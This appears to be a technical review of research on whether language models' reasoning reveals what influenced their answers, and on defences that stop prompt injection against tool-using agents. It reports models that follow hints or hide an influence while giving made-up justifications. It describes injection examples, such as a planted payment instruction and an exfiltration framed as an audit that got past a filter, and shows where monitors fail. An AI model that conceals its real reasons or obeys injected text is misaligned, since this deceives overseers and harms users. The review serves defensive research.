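Models often follow a hint but give other reasons for their answers. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), a number sequence should continue with 1, but a hint suggests 0. All seven models compared switched to 0, and most of them made up a justification that did not mention the hint. *CRoS* proposes a training reward that makes models acknowledge such hints more openly.

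A monitor catches far more of these influences when the prompt tells the model to hide them. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models tasks with an irrelevant detail that tended to change the result. For instance, a user choosing a flight mentions that people have criticized one airline's labour practices, or a patient remarks that Mercury is in retrograde. The detail was a passing remark in one version, while in the other the prompt told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning. The table gives the share of changed results in which the monitor detected the influence.

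| Task | Model told to use and hide the detail | Detail mentioned in passing | In passing, with a system prompt to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 60% | 5% (Grok 3 Mini: 75%) | Not tested |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

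The instruction to conceal usually appeared in the models' reasoning, which made those cases easier for the monitor to catch. Details mentioned in passing appeared there less often, except when the models were choosing software libraries, and the monitor caught nearly all of those cases.

The last column is the most worrying for developers. It shows results for system prompts a developer might write to reduce bias, such as an instruction to base the analysis on price, timing and convenience. With such a prompt, the models changed their everyday choices almost as often as before, but the monitor detected the cause in only 5% of cases. The prompt would therefore hide most of the evidence of the bias without reducing it much.

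These figures are probably optimistic, because Duzan and Stickland told the monitor exactly which detail to look for. For the three Claude models, however, the monitor had only a summary of the reasoning, since Anthropic's interface does not provide the full text. Detection rates don't count false alarms, so they can't be compared with an AUROC.

A test that removes the passing remark would detect its influence whether or not the reasoning mentions it, but the tester must know which remark to remove. Attribution methods such as ContextCite address this by testing every sentence, which requires many more runs.

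### Reading the reasoning or the hidden states

Ferreira and colleagues compared monitors that read a model's written reasoning with a probe that reads its hidden states as it writes the answer. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and trained it to rely on hints to produce enough cases to detect. One text monitor was a prompted Qwen3-14B, and another was a language model trained on labelled examples. The simplest method flagged every answer that matched the hint. The table gives average AUROCs for the version of the model that writes out its reasoning. The "new" columns cover datasets the monitors had not trained on.

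| Monitor | Maths | Maths, new | Common sense | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Prompted model reads the reasoning | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained model reads the reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe reads the hidden states | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Reading the reasoning worked about as well as the probe for maths questions, but much worse for common-sense ones. The main reason seems to be that a hinted answer in maths often contradicts the calculation before it. In one of the *CRoS* examples, a model sets out to compute 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, which is 0.234375, but gives the hinted answer, 0.24609375. In Ferreira and colleagues' maths data, the answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and in 4% of other cases. For common-sense questions, they counted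 how often the reasoning never mentioned the chosen answer, which happened in 26% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and in 7% of other cases. A model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer to a common-sense question, so a reader has less to notice.

The monitors may get part of these scores by recognizing difficult questions. All the hints were correct, and the fully trained models gave the hinted answer more than 93% of the time, so they relied on the hint mostly for questions they would otherwise have got wrong. A monitor could therefore do well by estimating how hard the question was for the model, without detecting the hint's influence. Consistent with this, a trained text monitor still reached 0.87 on the new maths problems for a version of the model that wrote only its answer.

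Some models now do their intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words, so there is no written reasoning to check. The probe still worked for two such models on new maths problems, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85, but it reached only 0.74 and 0.53 on new common-sense questions. It therefore can't reliably replace readable reasoning.

### Image or text

The monitors so far looked for a particular hint, but an overseer usually wants to know more generally which source the answer came from. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (April 2026), using geometry problems contained entirely in an image. The only informative text was a misleading hint, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B". A model that followed the hint was therefore relying on text when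 it should have relied on the image.

One monitor was told that there might be a hint and judged whether it had influenced the reasoning. The other was told nothing about hints and judged whether the model had relied mainly on the text or on the image. The reasoning came from four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two of which had special training in step-by-step reasoning.

The second monitor did better on the two models not trained to reason. They rarely mentioned the hint, but their short explanations often clashed with the image. The models trained to reason gave the opposite result. They mentioned the hint more often, so the first monitor could find it, but they also worked it into long, coherent arguments that seemed to be about the image. The second monitor often mistook these for visual reasoning. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored about the same in a smaller check,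 so a weak monitor was probably not the main cause. This is discouraging for efforts to judge what a model relied on from its reasoning, because overseers mostly monitor the reasoning of models trained to produce it.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tracked how the probability of each answer changed while 18 models reasoned. The models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. In those cases the later steps may have had little effect on the answer, whatever they mentioned.

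### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning becomes part of the context for its final answer, so an experimenter can measure the answer's reliance on that reasoning in the usual way, by changing the text. Xin (October 2026) did this in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, using a puzzle in which every step has one correct result. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model writes out their contents after each swap.

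Suppose the first step swaps boxes 1 and 2, so the correct order is B, A, C, D. Xin replaces it with a wrong order, such as D, A, C, B, and lets the model continue. If the next step swaps boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written order gets D, A, B, C, while a model that ignores it and works from the original problem gets B, A, D, C.

Larger models followed the altered step much more often. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. It rose from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3. Across all 25 models, the rate correlated with accuracy on the unaltered steps at 0.99. Qwen3 models with and without instruction training relied on the steps about equally once they could do the task.

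That correlation suggests a problem with the measure. A model counts as following the altered step only if it carries out all the remaining swaps correctly, so a model that makes mistakes scores low however much it relies on the text. The smallest Qwen3 base model returned to the correct sequence in only 4% of cases and ended in some other wrong order in 77%, so it was mostly making errors, with little sign that it was ignoring the altered step. Xin partly corrects for this by looking only at problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the change. Larger models still followed the change more often, but they are also less likely to make mistakes in the later swaps. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that models rarely recover from an altered step in this puzzle, and weaker evidence that larger models rely on their steps more.

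In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that on many tasks larger models depended less on their written reasoning. This seems to point the other way, but the puzzle helps explain it. Xin suggests that larger models can solve more problems without writing anything down, which makes their written steps redundant. When Xin asked for the answer alone, the smallest instruction-trained Qwen3 model solved 9% of two-swap puzzles and the largest solved 58%. With four or more swaps, every capable model was at chance, so it needed the written steps. Removing redundant reasoning changes little, just as removing a document changes little when the model already knows the fact it repeats.

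The largest models in this experiment had 14 billion parameters, and Xin turned off Qwen3's longer reasoning mode. Much stronger models can probably solve longer puzzles without writing out the steps.

Duzan and Stickland found a similar limit when they made the irrelevant detail harder to use. Instead of stating directly that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws, the prompt contained scattered facts that linked the airline to the violation through several other companies. The models now had to work out the connection, and often did so in writing. Six links were enough to make most models write it down, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. On the details that could take this form, detection in everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, so the monitor still missed about half of the cases.

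An answer can also depend on written reasoning that omits the answer's original source. A model might see a hint, invent an argument for the hinted answer, and then base its answer on that argument. Altering the argument would change the answer, so a test like Xin's would show strong reliance on the reasoning even though the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

### Correcting the explanation or the answer

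Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to fill such gaps. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, collected cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, then asked for its reasons. They also tried to improve the explanations with a measured attribution. Their method computes a relevance score Rᵢ for each token of the question, which estimates how much that token contributed to the answer. While the model writes its explanation, the software adds this score to the attention Aᵢ that the model pays to the token:

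A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + α·Rᵢ

α sets the strength, and setting it too high makes the text repetitive. The next table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that credited the hint, with 1,000 cases for each kind of hint. For the last column, the prompt included an instruction to list any hint from outside the question, and the software did not adjust the model's attention.

| Source of the hint | "What were the reasons behind your choice?" | Same question, with adjusted attention | Prompt asks about hints |
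|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Information obtained without permission | 9% | 16% | 48% |
| Code for grading the answer | 3% | 11% | 25% |
| Metadata | 3% | 10% | 7% |

The adjustment helped with every kind of hint, but most explanations still left the hint out. It also requires access to the model's internals, so Alon and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-4o, which they could only prompt. GPT-4o's explanations credited the professor in 54% of 50 cases and the metadata in none. Llama's explanations credited a Stanford professor more often than a taxi driver (21% of cases versus 2%), although hints from both had changed its answer.

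*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that keeps a model's explanation and changes the answer to fit it. The paper distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which credit something that did not. In an example of an incomplete explanation, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman both before and after the experimenters swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason.

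Their method, the removal wrapper, has four steps:

1. A second model lists the separate pieces of information in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains its answer, and the second model marks which pieces the explanation credits.
3. The second model removes all the other pieces from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

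If the nursing explanation lists skills and age but not gender, the model has to choose again without knowing anyone's gender. This check takes several extra calls but no access to the model's internals.

To test the wrapper, Luo and colleagues measured how strongly each piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it, then correlated the two. On questions with planted hints, the wrapper raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. They also tried simply telling the models to ignore the user's opinion. When a hint still changed the answer, Qwen's explanations credited it only 2% of the time, down from 23%, and Gemma's never did. This resembles the effect of Duzan and Stickland's system prompts.

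The gains were smaller on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social biases. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B, and hardly at all for Qwen3.5-9B. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in every case. Qwen3.5-9B often credited different information when asked the same question again, so the wrapper removed different things each time. Correlation is also only one measure of an explanation's faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions against assuming that one such measure generalizes to other models, tasks and kinds of explanation.

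The wrapper does nothing about unsound explanations, which limits its use against prior reliance. Suppose the shop's assistant answers "two years" from memory but attributes the answer to the warranty document in its explanation. The wrapper would keep the document because the explanation mentions it, and the model could answer from memory again. Although removing text from the context can eliminate a hidden hint, the model still has what it learned in training.

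## Can reliance scores guard an agent that uses tools?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as functions that read email, search files or send money. Like a model that answers questions from documents, it can fail by ignoring its context, but it can also fail by following the wrong part of it. At each step, the agent either gives a final answer or writes a tool call, which names a function and its arguments. Software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses the next step. Some results contain text that strangers wrote. The question then is whether an action came from the user's request or from untrusted text, rather than whether an output came from the context or the prior.

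*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated bank. A user asks an agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and follow the instructions in it. The landlord's notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change a scheduled payment. But an attacker has added a message to the file to trick the agent into sending money to a certain account. The message says that the agent is seeing only a preview and must make this payment to see the rest.

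In indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in a document or tool result divert the agent from the user's task. The attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the attack as a way around authorization, because the agent gives text it received as data the same authority as the user's instructions. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract sensitive information by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything.

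One defence is to search incoming text for suspicious instructions, but an attacker can word them in many ways. In an example from He and colleagues, an injection got past PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injected instructions. The injection presented sending a company's internal messages to an outside website as a routine audit step. Several groups therefore test what the agent's action depends on, regardless of how the text is worded.

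### Running the agent without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, check whether the agent would take the same action if it had never seen the user's request. Their defence works as follows at each step:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it back.
2. The software runs the agent again with the tool results so far, but without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. In place of the request it puts a neutral prompt: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
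3. It adds any tool calls from this second run to a list that it keeps for the whole task.
4. It compares the held-back call with every call on the list, using an embedding model. If any similarity exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent.

In the landlord example, the second run would probably find the false message and make the same payment, which would trigger the alarm. The software keeps a list because a hijacked agent may first do part of the user's task, so the two runs can reach the malicious call at different steps. It ignores the text the agent writes around the call, since that text can differ even when both runs carry out the attack. When Zhu and colleagues included this text in the comparison, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 17%.

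MELON's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The version they used combines 97 user tasks with injected ones to make 629 attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, 16.1% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.24% with MELON, averaged over four styles of injection. However, the agent completed only 68% of attack-free tasks with MELON, compared with 80% without it. Repeating the user's request after the tool results, a simpler defence, left the agent as useful as before, but 9.2% of attacks still succeeded. With a trained classifier screening the text, 2.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 38% of attack-free tasks. MELON combined with the repeated request did better than MELON alone, with 76% of attack-free tasks completed and 0.32% of attacks successful.

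MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 attack-free tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not detection errors. They have a point, because anyone who can edit the list can control the agent. But the user did ask for those tasks, and the test can't reflect that, because the list produces the same actions without the request. MELON might stop the legitimate rent change for the same reason.

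The paper also offers a guarantee for a version that uses n different neutral prompts and averages the similarities. If the expected similarity is 0.3 for benign actions and 0.7 for malicious ones, and the threshold is 0.5, then each error rate is at most

exp(−2n · 0.2²)

which is about 0.03% for 100 prompts. The bound fails for attacks that the extra runs don't reproduce as tool calls. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed in one set of tests, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. More prompts would not have helped, because MELON compares only tool calls.

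### Comparing the request with each passage

CausalArmor measures support from the request and from each tool result separately. It checks only privileged actions, meaning those that can do harm, such as sending, writing or executing something. Let Y be the proposed call, C the context, and X either the user's request U or one untrusted passage S. Kim and colleagues use the leave-one-out score, divided by the number of tokens |Y| because long calls would otherwise get larger scores:

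Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

The software flags a passage S if

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

With the margin τ at 0, the guard flags any passage that supports the tool call more than the user's request does. It flags more passages when τ is larger, and none when τ is very negative.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice and gives her account number, while an email in the context tells the agent to pay Mallory. The next table shows invented log-probability losses for two possible tool calls, each 20 tokens long.

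| Proposed payment | Loss without the request | Loss without the email | Δ(U) | Δ(S) | Flagged at τ = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 38 nats | 0 nats | 1.9 | 0 | No |
| To Mallory | 2 nats | 36 nats | 0.1 | 1.8 | Yes |

Kim and colleagues look for a difference between the support an action gets from the request and the support it gets from a single passage, because an injection sharply lowers the first and raises the second. They do not treat low support from the request as a sign of attack by itself, since an agent can also lose track of its task through lack of ability. In that case, no single passage should have unusually high support.

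Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs, so a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the scores even when the agent is Gemini 3 Pro. The scores measure the smaller model's reliance rather than the agent's, but they worked well enough in practice. Kim and colleagues tried computing them with models of several sizes and families, and almost no attacks succeeded when the model had more than 12 billion parameters.

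When a passage is flagged, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts, and the software hides any reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it. The agent then chooses again instead of having its action blocked. In the landlord example, a version that cleaned the file but left the reasoning in place didn't stop the attack, because the agent had already written that it must pay to unlock the file, and it sent the money. On average, hiding the reasoning cut successful attacks from 1.75% to 0.29%.

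Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task of T steps:

P(success) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ))

M is the number of possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the cleaned passages are absent, and γ measures how much those passages add to that preference. With 10 steps, 20 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.9%. But the proof assumes that cleaning always makes γ positive, which is much of what a defender would want to show.

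### Removing the commands but keeping the facts

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any commands. He and colleagues wanted a baseline that separates them. They define the control effect of outside text on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p₀ is the probability of the call when the text still supplies information but can no longer direct the agent. This has the same form as PMI. Its baseline resembles a minimally edited document, with the commands as the part that changes. AttriGuard approximates the test without needing probabilities:

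1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it back.
2. A second model rewrites the outside text. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into descriptions, so that an order to email a file becomes a remark that the text asks for this.
3. The agent chooses again from the same point, with the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the rewritten text.
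4. The software runs the original call if the agent makes exactly the same call again. If the agent uses the same function with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If the agent does not use that function, the software blocks the original call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents the two runs from diverging for unrelated reasons. The method uses the rewritten text only for checking, because rewriting can lose details that the agent needs. When He and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini act on the rewritten text, it completed 62% of attack-free tasks, compared with 71% under the normal procedure. When they rewrote only the structured data, the defense was too weak, and 12% of attacks succeeded.

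On AgentDojo, no attack from four standard templates succeeded against any of the four agents protected by AttriGuard. CaMeL, a defence that plans the tool calls before the agent reads any outside text, also stopped every attack, but with it Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 38% of attack-free tasks. The table compares each team's results for its own defence against a common type of injection that poses as an important message from the user.

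| Defence | Agent | Successful attacks, without → with defence | Attack-free tasks completed, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | GPT-4o | 51% → 1.0% | 80% → 68% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% → 0.6% | 54% → 56% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 93% → 87% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% → 0% | 58% → 67% |
| AttriGuard | Llama-3.3-70B | 22% → 0% | 60% → 54% |

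Each row of the last column comes from fewer than 100 tasks, so one task changes a figure by about a percentage point, and small differences could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, where attackers plant injections in the product catalogue of a simulated shop. CausalArmor reduced the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 3.7%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 74% to 71%. He and colleagues tested defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. All of them let more attacks through under these conditions, though AttriGuard held up much better than the others.

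AttriGuard's results leave out some of the hardest cases. He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 attacks and 4 of 96 user tasks, either because the attack needed no tool call or because the user had delegated the decision to text that an attacker could change. For a request such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", an attacker can add an item to the list. Tasks of this kind caused all of MELON's false alarms. He and colleagues acknowledge that the more a user delegates to outside text, the less that text needs to command the agent, so the test has less to detect.

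### How the defences did in a rival's test

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fourth defence and tested it alongside the other three. AgentSentry reruns a step with the user's request either present or replaced by a test prompt, and with the outside text either original or cleaned. The main sign of an attack is that the proposed action disappears when AgentSentry removes only the suspected instructions and keeps the request. It also tracks the scores over three steps to catch instructions that take effect late. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

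The table gives ranges over three agents (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max), each with 949 attacks of three styles and 97 attack-free tasks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | User's task completed despite the attack | Unneeded interventions on attack-free tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
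| MELON | 1–2% | 28–41% | 14–24% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard did considerably worse here than in their developers' own tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had a reason to favour their own method, and the agents and injections were different, so the table is weak evidence for the exact ranking but better evidence that the published results depend on the set-up. AgentSentry did worse on longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and it intervened unnecessarily on 9 of 96 attack-free tasks.

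The harm from an unneeded intervention depends on what happens next. CausalArmor intervened on about half or more of the attack-free tasks, but the agents completed only 4 to 17 percentage points fewer of them than without a defence, probably because cleaning usually keeps the facts. Letting the agent continue also helped AgentSentry. In a set of office tasks under attack, Qwen3-Max completed the user's task 92% of the time with the full method, but 55% when the software stopped the agent after an alarm.

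### The source of a value and the right to act

Agents often need outside information to do what the user asked. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up. The number must then influence the payment, even though the user chose whom to pay. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) tested how this affects defences that treat outside influence as a warning sign.

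They first looked at 29 privileged actions in ordinary benchmark tasks, with no attacks. When the user had supplied the value the action needed, the request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases. When the agent had to look the value up, this fell to 17%. The sample was small, and the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways.

To isolate the cause, Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases, divided equally among payments, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a Slack workspace. Each case had two versions with the same permission, action and intended effect, but the needed value came from the user's message in one and from a legitimate tool in the other. They scored both versions with CausalArmor's formula, which is the request's support minus the support from untrusted text, so a lower score looks more like an attack.

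The score fell in all 24 cases, whether Llama-3.3-70B or Gemma-3-12B computed it. The average drop was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. With Llama, the request's support fell by 0.43 and the tool's rose by 0.75. With τ at 0, moving the value alone got a legitimate action flagged in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose the call that pays Alice has 20 tokens, and 12 of them are the digits of her account number. Without a source for the number, the model can only guess each digit with a probability of about 1/10, which is a surprisal of 2.3 nats per digit, or about 28 nats in all. The user's wish to pay Alice might account for another 10 nats, because it determines the function and recipient.

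| Source of the account number | Support from the request | Support from the tool result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | (28 + 10) / 20 = 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| The bank's lookup tool | 10 / 20 = 0.5 | 28 / 20 = 1.4 | −0.9 |

The number takes up most of the call and is almost impossible to guess, so whichever text contains it gets most of the credit. The choice of recipient matters far more to the user but contributes fewer nats. Ahad and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The value that moved accounted for 99.7% of the change in Llama's scores and 96.4% in Gemma's.

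They then compared the effect with that of a real violation, in which the payment goes to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorized actions looked more like attacks on average, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the score contains some information about attacks. But harmlessly moving a value shifted the score more on average than changing the authorization did. This was true in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma, so individual cases varied a lot.

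No threshold separated authorized from unauthorized actions well. With τ at 0, the rule flagged 63% of authorized and 75% of unauthorized actions using Llama's scores, and 73% and 92% using Gemma's. A threshold that produced no false flags in the test caught only 25% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 38% with Gemma.

### What the defences block

AttriGuard should handle a looked-up account number better, because its rewriting keeps facts. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard's check on the same 24 cases, 240 times for authorized actions and 240 times for unauthorized ones.

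| | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the second run, so passed automatically | 70 of 240 (29%) | 138 of 240 (58%) |
| Blocked, of those that the judging model reviewed | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |
| Blocked in total | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

The judging model was stricter with unauthorized actions, but it reviewed fewer of them. In more than half of the unauthorized runs, the agent repeated the same wrong call after the rewriting, and exact matches pass without review. Ahad and colleagues could not establish whether conflicting instructions in the outside text caused those matches. Their results also don't show that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often in general, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in blocking rates extends from 36 points lower for unauthorized actions to 15 points higher.

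These figures cover only the check's decisions, and an agent can recover after a block. In a separate experiment, Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 ordinary tasks, with and without AttriGuard. When the outside text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The authorized outcome occurred in 54% of runs without it and 67% with it, though that difference could be due to chance. They had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorized outcomes more when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but found the opposite.

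In runs with the conflicting instruction, the software blocked 13 unauthorized actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent then did what the user wanted. The software also blocked nine authorized actions, and the user's intended outcome was lost every time. Blocking sometimes also weakened later protection. In the version that Ahad and colleagues tested, 18 of 168 privileged calls ran without the usual check after an earlier intervention. They traced this to the software's control flow, and a local patch restored the check.

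### Measuring attacks and measuring authorization

The developers' benchmarks are good evidence that these defences stop many known attacks, at least in the conditions they tested, but much weaker evidence that the scores detect a lack of authorization. A successful attack changes the outside text, the action and its authorization all at once. A score that depended only on the outside text, and not on whether the user had authorized the action, could therefore still do well in such a test.

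Ahad and colleagues changed these things separately, so their experiment is better evidence of what the score measures. It is weak evidence of how often a defence fails in use, because they built the 24 cases for the experiment and supplied the unauthorized actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. They also had to reconstruct CausalArmor's scoring from the paper because its code was not available. In a calibration test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 3.4% of attacks succeeded against their version, compared with about 0.4% to 0.6% in the original results. CausalArmor responds to a flag by cleaning the passage, so a false flag on Alice's account number might only delay the task. In another check, the reconstruction flagged 18 of 26 benign actions, but this did not show that any of those tasks failed.

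AttriGuard sharply reduced unauthorized outcomes in the live experiment. This suggests the opposite of the matched cases, but both results can be true. Outside text often influences the agent's actions in successful injections, so acting on that influence can prevent many of them. Because outside text also often influences legitimate actions, a score that measures this influence can't show whether a particular action is allowed.

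Ahad and colleagues recommend using influence as evidence and checking authorization separately. For the payment, this would mean comparing the recipient with the person the user named, wherever the account number came from. A model that reads the text can make this comparison, but not reliably. Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the influential text and applies written rules to it. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions.

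The comparison is even harder when the request is vague. In the landlord example, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in the file, which include both the rent change and the attacker's payment. To allow the rent change and refuse the payment, a check must infer that the user meant only the landlord's instructions.

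## What does monitoring every output cost, and does a direct check do better?

CausalArmor limits its overhead by checking only the actions that can do harm. A monitor for question answering or summarization has to check every output, because any of them can be unfaithful, even though most will be faithful.

### The cost of checking one answer

Suppose a model reads 8,000 tokens of context, split into 40 equal passages, and writes a 300-token answer. The original run processes 8,300 tokens. Leave-one-out runs the model over the answer 40 more times, each time with one 200-token passage removed, and so processes 40 × 8,100 = 324,000 tokens. ContextCite runs the model over the answer with 32 random subsets of the passages. Each subset contains half the passages on average, so these runs process about 32 × 4,300 = 137,600 tokens.

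| Method | Extra tokens | Extra work, compared with the original run | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 324,000 | 39 times | Probabilities for a given answer |
| ContextCite, 32 subsets | 137,600 | 17 times | Probabilities for a given answer |
| Replacing the whole context (LUMINA) | 8,300 | About the same again | Probabilities and hidden states |
| Deleting the whole context (PMI) | 300 | 4% | Probabilities for a given answer |
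| Attention weights (AT2) | None | Less than half | Attention weights or hidden states |
| Hidden-state projection (DarkLens) | None | Almost nothing | Hidden states |

Deleting the context takes far less compute than replacing it, because it leaves the model little to read except the answer. AT2 has to be trained once, so it uses less total compute than ContextCite only after roughly 2,000 answers.

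Token counts are a reasonable measure of computation. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, estimate that a model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. But token counts overstate the delay from scoring a finished answer, because a model can score all the tokens at once, whereas it has to write them one at a time.

Kuleshova and colleagues call the overhead of their projection negligible, and arithmetic supports this. The dark space of an 8-billion-parameter model has 205 directions of 4,096 numbers each, so projecting a token's vector onto it uses about 840,000 numbers, roughly one ten-thousandth of the model's parameters. The other half of DarkLens, the parametric knowledge score, takes more compute because it applies the unembedding matrix before and after each chosen feed-forward layer. In Llama-3.1-8B that matrix has about 525 million numbers, so each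 chosen layer adds about 13% to the compute for an answer token. But the answer makes up only 300 of the 8,300 tokens, so each layer adds about 0.5% to the compute for the whole request.

### Making ablations cheaper

**Caching** avoids repeated work by storing a transformer's keys and values, intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the software removes passage 30, it can reuse the stored results for the first 29 passages. In the example, this cuts leave-one-out from 324,000 tokens to 168,000. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured a speed-up of 1.6 times, compared with 2 in theory. Caching hardly helps ContextCite, because a random subset usually leaves out one of the first passages, and the model must then recompute everything after it.

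**Grouping** tests large blocks before small ones. With eight groups of five passages, the software could remove each group in turn, keep the two most influential groups, and test their ten passages separately. That takes about 79,000 tokens, less than ten times the original run. Grouping works if a group's score is close to the sum of its members' scores. On HotpotQA, the scores of whole paragraphs and the summed scores of their sentences correlated at 0.97. But like leave-one-out, grouping can miss a fact that two groups both state.

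**A proxy model** is a smaller model that scores the large model's answer. A 1-billion-parameter proxy could do all 40 ablations for a 70-billion-parameter model's answer with about half the computation of the original run. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that on HotpotQA, scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores at 0.94 and 0.88. Combining all three methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so attributing an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

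These correlations are good evidence that a proxy can find the passage with the relevant information, but weaker evidence that it can detect prior reliance, because a small model has learned fewer facts. If the large model learned the warranty period in training and the small one did not, the proxy will give the document a high score even though the large model could have answered without it.

**Batching** processes several inputs at once. Kim and colleagues put the full context and all the shortened versions into one batch for their 12-billion-parameter proxy, and say this reduces the overhead to a single run. This is true of the delay if the hardware has room for the batch, but the amount of computation stays the same. On a busy server, the extra copies use capacity that could have served other requests.

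### Attention maps and closed models

Every run computes attention weights, but the software that serves the model often doesn't keep them. In the example, the attention map for a single head has 8,300 × 8,300, or about 69 million, weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so storing every full map at two bytes per weight would take about 141 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics card can hold. FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, works through the map in small blocks and never stores all of it, so a detector that needs the complete map would force the operator to use slower code.

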